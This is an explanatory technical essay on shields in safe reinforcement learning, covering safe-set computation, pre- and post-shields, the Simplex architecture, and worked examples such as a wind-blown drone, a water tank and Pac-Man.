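# When safety constraints are easier to satisfy than task objectives in reinforcement learning

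## What a shield does and what it assumes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Some of those attempts go wrong, which matters far more when the agent is controlling a vehicle than when it is playing a board game.

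A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions, both during and after training. Engineers compute it before the agent runs, using a model of the agent's environment and a rule about what must never happen. A shield is useful only when following the rule is easier than doing the task and the agent always has a safe action available.

### A drone in the wind

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains the setting with a drone that delivers a package across a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Each cell is a state. At every step the drone picks an action (north, east, south or west), but a southwest wind makes the result uncertain. If the drone chooses north in cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into 5B, which contains a building.

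A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The agent chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. A good policy has a high expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of the rewards at successive steps, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent does not initially know the transition probabilities or where the rewards are, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

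### Why a penalty does not prevent accidents

A penalty for accidents, such as a reward of −1 each time the drone collides, changes the agent's behavior only after an accident has happened. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent that learns without a model will not avoid a harmful action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

An agent can keep having accidents even after it has learned to avoid most of them. Saunders and colleagues tested this on the Atari game Pong, where they declared the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. A human first blocked every attempt to enter it. The agent was then free to enter but received a penalty larger than the best score it could earn in a whole game, so entering was never worthwhile. The rate of entries fell to a low level and stayed there. The researchers traced the continued entries to forgetting.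 While the agent kept away from the zone, its neural network gradually lost what it had learned about the zone, and the agent had to go back in to learn it again.

That experiment is nine years old, but newer work shows the same pattern. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Without a shield, the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The exact rates mean little because they come from five runs in a toy grid, but a builder should expect the same combination of decent reward and continuing accidents. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats harmful actions as inevitable wherever exploration is unrestricted.

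Even an agent that has finished learning may accept some risk of accidents, because it maximises expected return and a penalty only lowers that return. In one of the drone experiments in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest route between the buildings, despite a relatively high risk of hitting one. Larger penalties can also hurt performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an agent in a small grid world received large penalties for unsafe actions and never earned as much reward as the other agents.

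Penalties do sometimes work. In another of the drone experiments, where a second drone tried to cause a collision, the unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid it and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it collided many times while learning, and nothing guaranteed that it would stop.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

A shield can enforce only certain kinds of rule. Computer scientists divide requirements on a system's behaviour into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made this division exact by treating a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states and a property as the set of runs it allows.

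- A property is a safety property if every forbidden run has a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. "The drone never collides" is one, since a collision happens at an identifiable moment and nothing later undoes it. "The drone reaches its target within 30 minutes" is another, because the violation is complete when the clock runs out.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour has some continuation that satisfies it. Examples are "the drone eventually reaches its target" and "every request for service eventually gets an answer". However long the drone has dawdled, it may still arrive.

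The difference matters because a shield has to step in at the right time. A safety property has a last moment at which stepping in still helps, but a liveness property doesn't, so a shield that forces the drone towards its target may be interrupting an agent that was about to go there anyway. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A mixed requirement such as "deliver the package without a collision" therefore always splits into a safety part, which suits a shield, and a liveness part, which does not. The drone can satisfy the safety part by never taking off, since it then breaks no rule against collisions.

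The deadline example shows that a requirement can formally be a safety property and still be hard to satisfy. A shield could in principle enforce the deadline, but it would have to find a route that reaches the target in time, which is most of the task.

Once the rule is chosen, the unsafe states of the model are those in which the rule has already been violated. For a rule about time, such as "a valve that opens stays open for at least three seconds", the engineer adds a small memory to the state (here, the seconds since the valve last moved) so that a violation still corresponds to an unsafe state.

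A shield has to do more than block the last step into an unsafe state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. The system has to stay out of every state in which braking would come too late. Such a state is a dead end, meaning that it is not yet unsafe but no policy can rule out a later violation from it. In the part of the drone's grid that Könighofer and colleagues work through, cell 4A is a dead end because the drone can leave it only by going north or east, and the wind can turn either move into a crash at 5B.

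The time between a mistake and its consequence varies a good deal. Saunders and colleagues observe that in Pong the paddle can avoid the forbidden zone by moving up at the last instant, whereas a player who loses a point often made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier.

Researchers use "dead end" in different senses. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the term only for states from which a bad outcome follows with probability 1, whatever the treatment. Shielding needs a wider sense, in which 4A counts as a dead end even though the drone might escape harm, depending on the wind. Könighofer and colleagues call such states "dangerous".

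### Before the agent or after it

Suppose for now that we have computed the safe set W, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid unsafe states for ever, whatever the environment does. An action a in state s is then safe if every state that can follow it (every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0) is in W. A shield can apply this test at either of two points.

Before the agent chooses an action, a pre-shield gives it a list of the actions that are safe in the current state. The agent makes the final choice from that list, so it never selects an unsafe action. The learning algorithm has to accept the list, usually as a mask over the actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, but a pre-shield can be hard to add to the others.

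A post-shield acts after the agent chooses an action. It lets a safe action through unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a safe one. It works with any learning algorithm, and Alshiekh and colleagues stress that it works even on a trained agent whose policy is fixed. If the action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the shield may project an unsafe action onto the set of safe ones, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

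The price of a post-shield is some confusion in the learning signal. If the agent proposes east, the shield substitutes north and a reward arrives, then that reward belongs to north. Könighofer and colleagues and the textbook both recommend crediting the action that the agent actually executed. That leaves open what to record for the rejected proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers:

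- The agent can record a punishment, and so learn that the action is unsafe without ever carrying it out. Nothing guarantees that unsafe proposals disappear from the final policy.
- The agent can record the same reward for the proposal as for the replacement. It then has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals, since the shield always turns them into something harmless.

Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, even if the agent seems to have learned to be safe.

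The choice also affects how well the agent does its task. In a larger grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best path, while those that submitted a single action or recorded punishments settled on worse ones.

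### A division of labour

In both placements, the shield uses a model to maintain safety, while the learner uses trial and error to increase reward. Each can work without information about the other's problem. Könighofer and colleagues note that the model behind the drone's shield, which prevents collisions, can leave out the temperature and even the position of the drone's target.

Alshiekh and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A hot-water tank holds up to 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that isn't known in advance.

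The shield needs only the flow limits and the valve rule. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, and from 94 the tank could reach 100. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, the lowest whole number from which three seconds of outflow leave any water in the tank. The combined model of the rule and the tank has 602 states and doesn't include the heater. Computing the shield took less than a second. The learner had to find the cheapest way to run the heater, and it found the best policy both with and without the shield, but significantly sooner with it.

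### The assumption, in two parts

The tank shows the arrangement at its best. For a shield to work elsewhere, two things have to hold.

**Shielding assumes that means simpler than the learning algorithm are enough for safety.** Alshiekh and colleagues write that, however complex the algorithm, "the safety criteria may still be enforced by possibly simple means". They are right to hedge twice. Their experiments support the claim in four domains, including a simulated car whose shield took two seconds to compute and received only which side had a wall within 60 pixels. But they chose the domains and the rules, and some of the simplicity came from information the learner didn't have. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, while the shield received inputs such as depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need instruments to measure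 these, and instruments can fail.

Building the model takes more work than computing the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model there is no way to know which actions to allow. Könighofer and colleagues add that every guarantee is relative to the model, so if the model omits something that matters for safety, the shield will not protect against it. Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding has so far seen little use in reinforcement-learning research, partly for lack of convenient software and partly because building a model takes effort and specialist skills. Their own software provides much of the missing convenience, but it generates models automatically only for a family of grid worlds, so most real systems still need a specialist to build the model. A fair comparison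 of safety with the task has to include this work, which makes the claim that safety is simpler less secure than the two-second computations suggest.

**A safe action must exist at every step.** Könighofer and colleagues note that it is formally impossible to compute a shield if no safe action exists, and that in practice the safety requirement must then be lowered, where possible. An example would be accepting a small probability of collision instead of none. Alshiekh and colleagues define a correct shield as one that, among other things, offers at least one action at every step.

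The requirement to stay safe at every step comes down to a condition on the starting state. By definition, every state in the safe set has some action that leads only to states in the set. If the agent starts in the set and the model is right, it never runs out of safe actions. It can run out if it starts outside the set, if the set is empty, or if the real wind is stronger than the wind in the model.

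The two parts can fail separately. When a car is at full speed a few metres from the cliff, the rule and the model are simple, but no action is safe. In other systems, a safe action may exist at every step, but nobody can build a model good enough to identify it.

Anyone building or judging a shield can start by asking what makes safety easier than the task, because without such a reason there is nothing simple to compute. The next step is to find the states that always leave a safe action and, for a physical machine, to check that its brakes and motors are strong enough to keep it in those states. If too few states qualify, the rule has to limit risk rather than rule it out. The designer then considers what the model may have left out, such as unmeasured dynamics, facts the sensors miss, and the plans of other agents. Any of these can leave the agent without a safe action, so the designer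 next chooses a fallback and then checks that the agent can still do its task under all these restrictions.

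## Four ways in which safety can be easier than the task

The claim that safety is easier than the task can mean four different things:

- The safety rule is easier to state than the goal.
- The part of the world that matters for safety is easier to model.
- Staying safe takes a simpler controller than doing the task.
- Safety is easier to enforce one step at a time.

A system can pass on one count and fail on another, so a builder should test each claim separately.

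### Easier to state

You can test whether a rule is easy to state by trying to write a short program that reads the machine's sensor signals and reports whether the machine is in an unsafe state. You can then try to write a program that scores how well the machine is doing its task, and compare the two.

Many tasks are also easy to state, so safety has this advantage less often than one might expect. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) scores the game with 10 points for each dot, −1 for each step, 500 for clearing the maze and −500 for getting caught. That is hardly longer than the safety rule "never get caught". Safety has a clearer advantage when the task is open-ended. For example, "drive considerately" is much harder to turn into a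 program than "stay below the speed limit".

A rule that is short in English can also take a lot of code. To avoid hitting anything, a car has to recognise obstacles from camera pixels and laser reflections. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) notes that engineers use machine learning for this job because nobody has a concise description of the right output for each input. An accelerometer can detect a crash, but a shield needs the distance to the obstacle before the crash.

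### Easier to model

A builder can find out whether safety needs a smaller model than the task does by listing the variables in the safety rule, then adding every variable that helps to predict one already on the list until there are none left to add. The shield's model can omit all other variables. A second list, made the same way but starting from the variables in the reward, shows how much larger the task model would be.

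In Pac-Man, the safety rule depends only on the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. In the model that Jansen and colleagues built, a ghost's next move depends on where it is and roughly where Pac-Man is, so the safety model needs only the positions and whose turn it is to move. The score also depends on which dots are left, and every extra dot doubles the number of states. For the classic maze, the safety model has about 10¹² states and the full model about 10⁵⁰. That difference is roughly what 126 dots would contribute, since 2¹²⁶ is close to 10³⁸. If the ghosts sped up as the dots ran out, the safety model would also need a count of the remaining dots, but not a record of which ones remained.

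A model with 10¹² states is still too large to analyse in one go, so the researchers cut it down further:

- They looked only ten steps ahead, which let them ignore any ghost too far away to reach Pac-Man in that time.
- They analysed each decision point separately.
- They computed the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results.

This left many models of about a million states each. A model checker, a program that computes how likely a model is to break a rule, could handle these one by one. The largest maze, 27 cells by 25 with four ghosts, needed 269,426 such computations and took about five and a half hours on a single processor core. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour by watching ghosts in small mazes and counting how often they took each turn.

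The shield then blocked moves that were much riskier than the safest one available. Over 300 training games in a 9-by-7 maze with one ghost, the agent won 4% of games without the shield and 84% with it. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 40%, and with three from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the agent won practically no games either way, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. In a second experiment, a forklift truck had to fetch packages in a warehouse without hitting other trucks. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest, raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

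The model sizes are stronger evidence than the win rates. The learner was basic and saw only a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, so a better learner might have gained less from the shield. The small model also looked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man. The researchers stopped at ten because errors in the learned ghost model accumulate over longer periods and the chance of eventually getting caught is often 1 anyway. But "not caught within ten steps" is an easier requirement than "never caught", and part of the reduction in model size came from that change.

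### Easier to achieve

A machine may need a sophisticated controller to do its task but only a simple one to stay safe. Lui Sha based the Simplex architecture, a software design, on this idea. *Using simplicity to control complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation Sha supervised, presents Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

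The argument begins with the cost of reliable software. A lecture based on Sha's slides, the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, models the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing as

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort that goes into developing it and k is a constant. Suppose that one program with the whole budget has R = 0.9. One might hope to do better by writing three independent versions and letting them vote. But each version then gets a third of the effort, so its reliability falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the chance that at least two of the three work is only about 0.82.

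Now suppose half the budget goes to the complex program and half to a safety controller a tenth as complex. The safety controller works with probability 0.9^0.2, or about 0.98. The complex program's probability of working drops to 0.81, but its failures no longer cause accidents as long as the safety controller takes over in time. These figures only show the direction of the effect, because the formula is based on assumptions about software (more complexity means more bugs, and the last bugs are the hardest to find), not on measurements.

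Costs from real projects support this. According to Jackson and colleagues, NASA's flight software has cost over $1,000 per line, against $10 to $50 for conventional software. Proving mathematically that a program is correct costs even more. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, was about 200,000 lines long and took 25 to 30 person-years. Few projects can afford such a proof for a complex controller, and it may be impossible for a large neural network.

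The University of Illinois lecture illustrates the division with a student, Joe, who has to write a sorting program. He knows how to write bubble sort, which is slow, but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quicksort right. He fails the course if his program gives a wrong answer, but only drops a grade if it is slow. Joe can run quicksort, check the output and fall back on bubble sort if the check fails. His program is then always correct and fast half the time.

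A machine cannot undo a bad command the way a sorting program can discard a wrong answer and start again, so the Simplex architecture has to switch controllers before anything goes wrong. The designer defines a safe region of states that excludes accidents and respects the machine's operating limits. A smaller recovery region within it contains the states from which the safety controller can always keep the machine in the safe region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains that a decision module monitors the machine and checks whether it would stay in the safe region if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. If the machine could leave the safe region, the module switches to the safety controller immediately. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies the design to controllers trained by reinforcement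 learning and adds a switch back once the system is safe and stable.

The recovery region can never be larger than the safe set W, because W contains every state from which some policy can keep the system safe, while the recovery region contains only those from which this particular controller can. Designers accept the smaller region because they can verify it.

The usual example is the Boeing 777. Its primary flight controller is a complex program whose behaviour is highly optimised over a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older Boeing 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. According to Purdue University lecture slides on Sha's work, the 777 also has three parallel control channels, each with three different makes of processor. This protects against faulty hardware, but a design error in a program will recur on every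 processor that runs it, so a second, simpler program is worth having.

A safety controller can be much simpler than the 747's control laws, which still have to fly an airliner. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

The test is to identify the safety controller and check that it can work without the abilities that made the main controller complex. Some systems fail this test immediately. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to balance a pole on a rotating arm. The safety requirement was that the pole must always stay balanced, which was also the task. The backup controller therefore has to do the same job as the neural network, and its only advantage is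 that engineers understand it better.

Self-driving cars are a harder case. Braking is simple, but Jackson and colleagues argue that interpreting the sensors is more complicated and error-prone than controlling the car. If the safety controller relies on the same neural network as the main controller to perceive the road, it will not brake for an obstacle that the network misses. Giving the safety controller its own simpler vision system doesn't solve the problem either. In snow, a crude laser-based monitor sensitive enough to catch a motorcycle will also brake for snowflakes, and one that ignores snowflakes may miss the motorcycle.

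Researchers have proposed at least two ways round this. In the design by Jackson and colleagues, the main controller must submit evidence with each proposed action, such as laser readings that show a clear path ahead. The sensors sign the readings digitally so that the controller cannot fake them, and the monitor only has to check the evidence, which is easier than finding it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, builds on a laser-based detector that uses no machine learning and provably detects any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The designer can use this guarantee to work out the maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. Safety then becomes easy to achieve, but only below that speed and for obstacles that are tall enough.

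### Easier to enforce one step at a time

Suppose several controllers take turns driving the same machine, in any order, and each chooses only safe actions. If the machine starts in the safe set W, it stays safe, because each controller leaves it in W for the next. This is why a shield can leave the choice among safe actions to a learner whose policy is still changing.

The condition applies to every action a controller might choose, so a controller can violate it without ever having had an accident. Suppose a robot has two policies, A and B. Policy A never enters a certain corridor, but if it did, it would drive at full speed into the wall at the end. Policy B drives through the corridor slowly. Neither policy has an accident on its own, but if A takes over from B halfway down the corridor, the robot crashes. Two policies can be mixed safely only if each chooses a safe action in every state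 of W, including states it would never reach by itself.

Bansal and colleagues prove a one-step version of the guarantee. Their algorithm executes the learned system's proposal if it meets the safety constraints. Otherwise it requests a revised proposal, and if that fails too, it uses the safety layer's own action, which meets the constraints. For the guarantee to hold beyond one step, the executed action must also leave the car in a state where the safety layer still has a safe action. The paper's assumptions ensure this for the safety layer's own action but not for the learned system's proposals, so a builder has to include this requirement in the constraints.

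Policies that reach a goal do not mix as well. Suppose a robot can get from its starting point to a target through an east aisle or a west aisle. Under the East policy, the robot goes from the start through the east aisle to the target, and if it is in the west aisle, it returns to the start first. The West policy is the same with the aisles swapped. Either policy, followed on its own, reaches the target from anywhere in at most three moves.

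When the two policies take turns, East moves the robot from the start into the east aisle, and West, whose route runs through the other aisle, moves it back to the start. If this continues, the robot alternates between the two places forever. It breaks no safety rule, and every move is one that a good policy would make.

Each policy makes progress along its own route. East's move takes the robot from two moves away to one, and West's takes it from three to two, but each move undoes the other policy's progress. A supervisor could prevent this by measuring the distance to the target in the same way for both policies and allowing only moves that reduce it. It would then forbid the move back to the start. However, working out that distance for every state means solving the task. Simpler remedies would work here, such as leaving each policy in charge for three moves in a row. Even choosing the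 policy by coin toss before each move would eventually get the robot to the target, in four moves on average instead of two. But a supervisor that checks only whether each move belongs to a good policy cannot guarantee that the robot will reach the target.

Engineers face a related problem. Nesti and colleagues warn that switching between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer doesn't handle the transitions properly.

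To apply the test, a builder can ask whether passing the proposed check at every step is enough to keep the system safe. It isn't enough if an action's effect depends on earlier actions that the state does not record, because the check may approve a series of actions that are harmless individually but harmful together.

### Avoiding and reaching are mirror images

The main objection to all this is that nothing in logic makes it easier to avoid a state than to reach one. Consider a finite game between an agent and its environment, in which both can see the full state. From each state, either the agent can stay out of the unsafe states for ever or the environment can force the game into one of them. If U is the set of unsafe states, then

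W = all states − the states from which the environment can force a visit to U.

An algorithm that finds where the environment can force a visit to U therefore also finds the safe set. But an agent with a goal also has to force a visit to a given set of states, so if the two players swap roles and the goal replaces U, the same algorithm finds the states from which the agent can reach its goal. In both cases the algorithm works backwards from the given set, and its running time grows with the size of the game in the same way.

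The same holds when chance is involved. The method that Jansen and colleagues used to compute the lowest possible probability of reaching a bad state can also compute the highest possible probability of reaching a good one. They note that, if the rewards were known, one could in theory build the full model and compute the best safe policy without any learning, but there are too many combinations of dots to do this in practice. Safety was easier in their experiments because it didn't depend on the dots, so it would lose this advantage in a game where it did.

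In some domains, safety is harder than the task. When a diabetic patient's blood sugar is too high, lowering it is easy, because enough insulin will always do it. Making sure it doesn't fall too low a few hours later is much harder.

The objection is correct about how much computation it takes to find a solution, so it rules out any general claim that safety is easier to model or achieve. A builder who claims this about a particular system has to point to something specific, such as variables that drop out of the model or a brake that works from every ordinary state. The objection does not, however, remove the difference in how policies mix. Safety requires only staying in the safe set, but a policy can stay among the states from which success is possible and never succeed. In the example with the two aisles, the robot never reaches the target, even though it could do so from every place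 it visits.

### The tests on four systems

The answers below are for typical designs, and a particular machine may differ. For drug dosing, the example is an insulin pump.

| System | Easier to state? | Easier to model? | Easier to achieve? | Easier to enforce step by step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | In part. "No collision" is short, but a definition of an obstacle in terms of sensor signals is not. | In part. Braking is easy to model, but other road users are not. | Usually. Braking is simpler than driving, if the car is slow enough for its sensors. | Yes, if the check includes the stopping distance. |
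| Aircraft in flight | Yes, for limits on height, speed and bank angle. | Yes, for terrain and flight dynamics. The destination can stay out. | In part. The aircraft cannot stop, so the safety controller has to keep flying it. | Yes, while there is enough height for a recovery manoeuvre. |
| Insulin pump | Yes. Blood sugar must not fall below a set level. | No. Meals, exercise and insulin decide both safety and success. | In part. The pump can stop, but insulin already in the body keeps working. | Only if the state records how much insulin is still active. |
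| Warehouse robot | Yes. The robot must not collide with anything. | Yes. Nearby vehicles matter, but the packages do not. | Usually. Stopping is simple, unless the robot is in another vehicle's way. | Yes for collisions, but not for deliveries. |

A "no" under modelling is the most serious for a shield, because the shield is built from the model. The insulin pump has this problem even though its rule is as clear as any in the table. A step-by-step check that looks only at the current dose and the current blood sugar would approve three doses in an hour if each were harmless by itself. Together they could be dangerous, because each dose keeps working for hours. As with the water-tank valve, the engineer has to add a memory to the state. Here it is the amount of insulin still active, which the pump must estimate because it cannot measure it directly.

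## Finding the states that always leave a safe action

Given the safety rule and a model of the environment with finitely many states, a short algorithm can compute the safe set W exactly. The algorithm treats the environment as an opponent trying to make the agent break the rule.

### Turning the rule and the model into a game

Engineers often write the rule in linear temporal logic, a notation that adds expressions such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic. For the water tank, half of the valve rule is "always, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, then it is also closed at the two steps after that." The other half swaps "open" and "closed". Standard methods translate such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that takes what happens at each step as input and stores only the information needed to detect a violation. For the valve rule, it stores the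 valve's position and how recently the valve moved.

The model of the environment is an abstraction that leaves out detail. Alshiekh and colleagues require it to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do, because missing behaviour would make the shield unsafe. The model may also include behaviour that the real environment never produces, though this makes the shield stricter than necessary. It omits probabilities, so "the wind blows the drone sideways 5% of the time" becomes "the wind may blow the drone sideways".

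The automaton and the abstraction then combine into a game in which each state pairs one state from each. At every step the agent picks an action and the environment picks any result that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the automaton ever registers a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues add the convention that the agent wins the game if the environment does something the abstraction rules out. A shield computed this way does not account for such events, which can still happen on a real machine. Each one proves that the abstraction is wrong, so a builder should log them.

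### The backward algorithm

The algorithm starts from the accidents and works backwards:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Find every unmarked state in which each action has at least one possible result that is already marked. Mark those states too.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. The states that remain unmarked are the safe set W.

In symbols, let S be the set of all states, U the set of unsafe states and Post(s, a) the set of states that can follow action a in state s. Then

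M₀ = U,

Mᵢ₊₁ = Mᵢ ∪ {s : for every action a, Post(s, a) contains a state in Mᵢ},

and W = S − M, where M is the set at which the sequence stops growing. It must stop, because every round except the last marks at least one new state and there are only finitely many.

Step 2 leaves a state unmarked if the agent has at least one action that cannot lead to a marked state, whatever result the environment chooses. On the drone's grid in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the first round marks cell 4A, and the second and third rounds mark cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps. Game theorists call the final marked set the attractor of the unsafe states, the term used in *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014).

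### Why the shield never runs out of actions

The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any state s in W. The algorithm stopped without marking s, so s has at least one action with no marked result. Every possible result of that action is in W, which makes it a safe action.
2. The shield allows only safe actions, so the next state is also in W, whatever the environment does.
3. Step 1 applies to that next state as well, and to the one after it. An agent that starts in W therefore always has a safe action.
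4. W contains no unsafe states, because the algorithm marked them all at the beginning. The agent therefore never breaks the rule.

The proof assumes that the agent starts in W and that the abstraction covers everything the environment really does. A builder can look up whether the starting state is in W, but no computation on the model can check whether the abstraction leaves out something the environment does.

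The algorithm must also mark only states from which the agent cannot guarantee safety, or it would discard usable ones. Suppose it marks a state in round i. Whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a state marked in an earlier round. Repeating this brings the game to an unsafe state in at most i steps. No policy can prevent this, even one that uses memory, so W contains every state from which the agent can guarantee safety.

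### Why the shield blocks no more than it must

If the shield blocks action a in a state of W, then a has at least one marked result, from which the environment can force a violation. Every shield that guarantees safety in this model must therefore block a too, so this shield is maximally permissive.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a winning strategy as maximally permissive if it allows every run that any other winning strategy allows. By a classical result, a safety game that the agent can win has exactly one such strategy, and it depends only on the current state of the game. So once the rule and the model are fixed, no other safe shield can be more permissive, and the shield can be a table that lists the allowed actions for each state.

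A shield is "maximally permissive" only relative to its abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, for every action the shield blocks, some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far would make that action lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The agent's actual environment may be much safer. The result also holds only for absolute safety, because when a builder accepts a limited risk, whether one more risky action is acceptable can depend on the risks the agent has already taken.

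### The water tank, worked through

The tank example is small enough that we can run the algorithm by hand. We count the water in whole litres. With the flow limits given earlier, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 each second while the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 while it is closed. Levels of 0 and 100 are unsafe.

A state must record the level, the valve's position, and how many more seconds (0, 1 or 2) the valve must stay there. That gives 99 × 6 = 594 states that are not yet unsafe, close to the 602 states in the game that Alshiekh and colleagues built.

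- **Round 1.** If the valve has to stay open and the level is 98 or 99, the tank can reach 100 in the next second. If the valve has to stay closed and the level is 1, the tank can run dry. This marks six states, because the valve may have one or two seconds left to wait in each case.
- **Round 2.** If the valve has to stay open for two more seconds and the level is 96 or 97, the level can be 98 or 99 a second later, with the valve still locked. Round 1 marked those states. In the same way, a valve that has to stay closed for two more seconds is too late at 2 litres. This marks three more states.
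- **Round 3.** There is nothing left to mark.

So the tank has only nine dead ends, and in all of them the valve is locked. When the valve is free to move, the agent always has at least one safe action:

| Action, when the valve is free to move | Levels at which it is safe | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a closed valve | 1 to 93 | Three seconds can add 6 litres, and 93 + 6 = 99. |
| Leave a closed valve closed | 2 to 99 | One second can remove 1 litre. |
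| Close an open valve | 4 to 99 | Three seconds can remove 3 litres, and 4 − 3 = 1. |
| Leave an open valve open | 1 to 97 | One second can add 2 litres. |

The 4-litre limit applies to closing the valve. A closed valve that is free to move can stay closed until the level falls to 1 litre, because opening it takes effect at once and an open valve lets in at least as much water as users can draw off.

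The table also shows that absolute safety requires blocking some actions that might not lead to an overflow. At 94 litres, opening the valve leads to an overflow only if water flows in at the full rate and nobody draws any for three seconds in a row. The shield still blocks the action because this is possible in the abstraction.

The assumption behind shielding can fail when the tank is too small. In an 8-litre tank, the agent can stay safe if it opens the valve only when 1 litre is left. In a 7-litre tank, even that is too risky, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The tank would run dry if the valve never opened and overflow if it never closed, so the marking spreads to every state. A shield therefore exists only for the larger tank, although the rule is equally short for both.

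### What shields did for learning

Alshiekh and colleagues computed their shields on an ordinary computer with 16 GB of memory, with the following results:

| Setting | What the shield enforced | Time to compute | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-by-9 grid with bombs | No crashes, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s | Faster |
| 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes into walls or the opponent | 0.6 s | Faster |
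| Car driving round a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s | Faster. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end. |
| *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board | Not reported | None |
| Water tank | No overflow, no dry tank, and three seconds between valve movements | Under 1 s | The same best policy, reached sooner |

A warning of walls within 60 pixels was enough for the car's shield because the car can turn away in a much shorter distance. It moves 3 pixels and turns at most 7.5 degrees per step, so a right-angle turn takes 12 steps. A car heading straight for a wall gets only about 23 pixels closer during that turn.

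Part of the shielded agents' faster learning in the grids came from extra updates rather than from avoiding accidents. Whenever the shield corrected an action, the agent updated its estimates for both the rejected action and the replacement. An agent that submitted a ranked list of three actions made up to four updates in one step, compared with one for an unshielded agent.

In *Seaquest*, the shielded agent never broke the two rules, but its score was no better. The submarine also has to avoid or destroy various objects, and the shield did nothing about those, so it probably left most of the game's difficulty to the learner.

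The shield had much more effect in the two-drone experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers modelled the hostile drone as an opponent that could make any move, and computed a pre-shield with an absolute guarantee. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent learned its task in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and it never collided. The researchers attribute this to the shield handling the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the second drone.

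Without a model, learning to stay safe was harder than learning to deliver the package. Safety was easy only for an algorithm that already had a model of how both drones could move. A shield is therefore most useful where safety is easy to compute but hard to learn. Where safety is also easy to learn, a shield still prevents accidents during training but is unlikely to improve the final policy.

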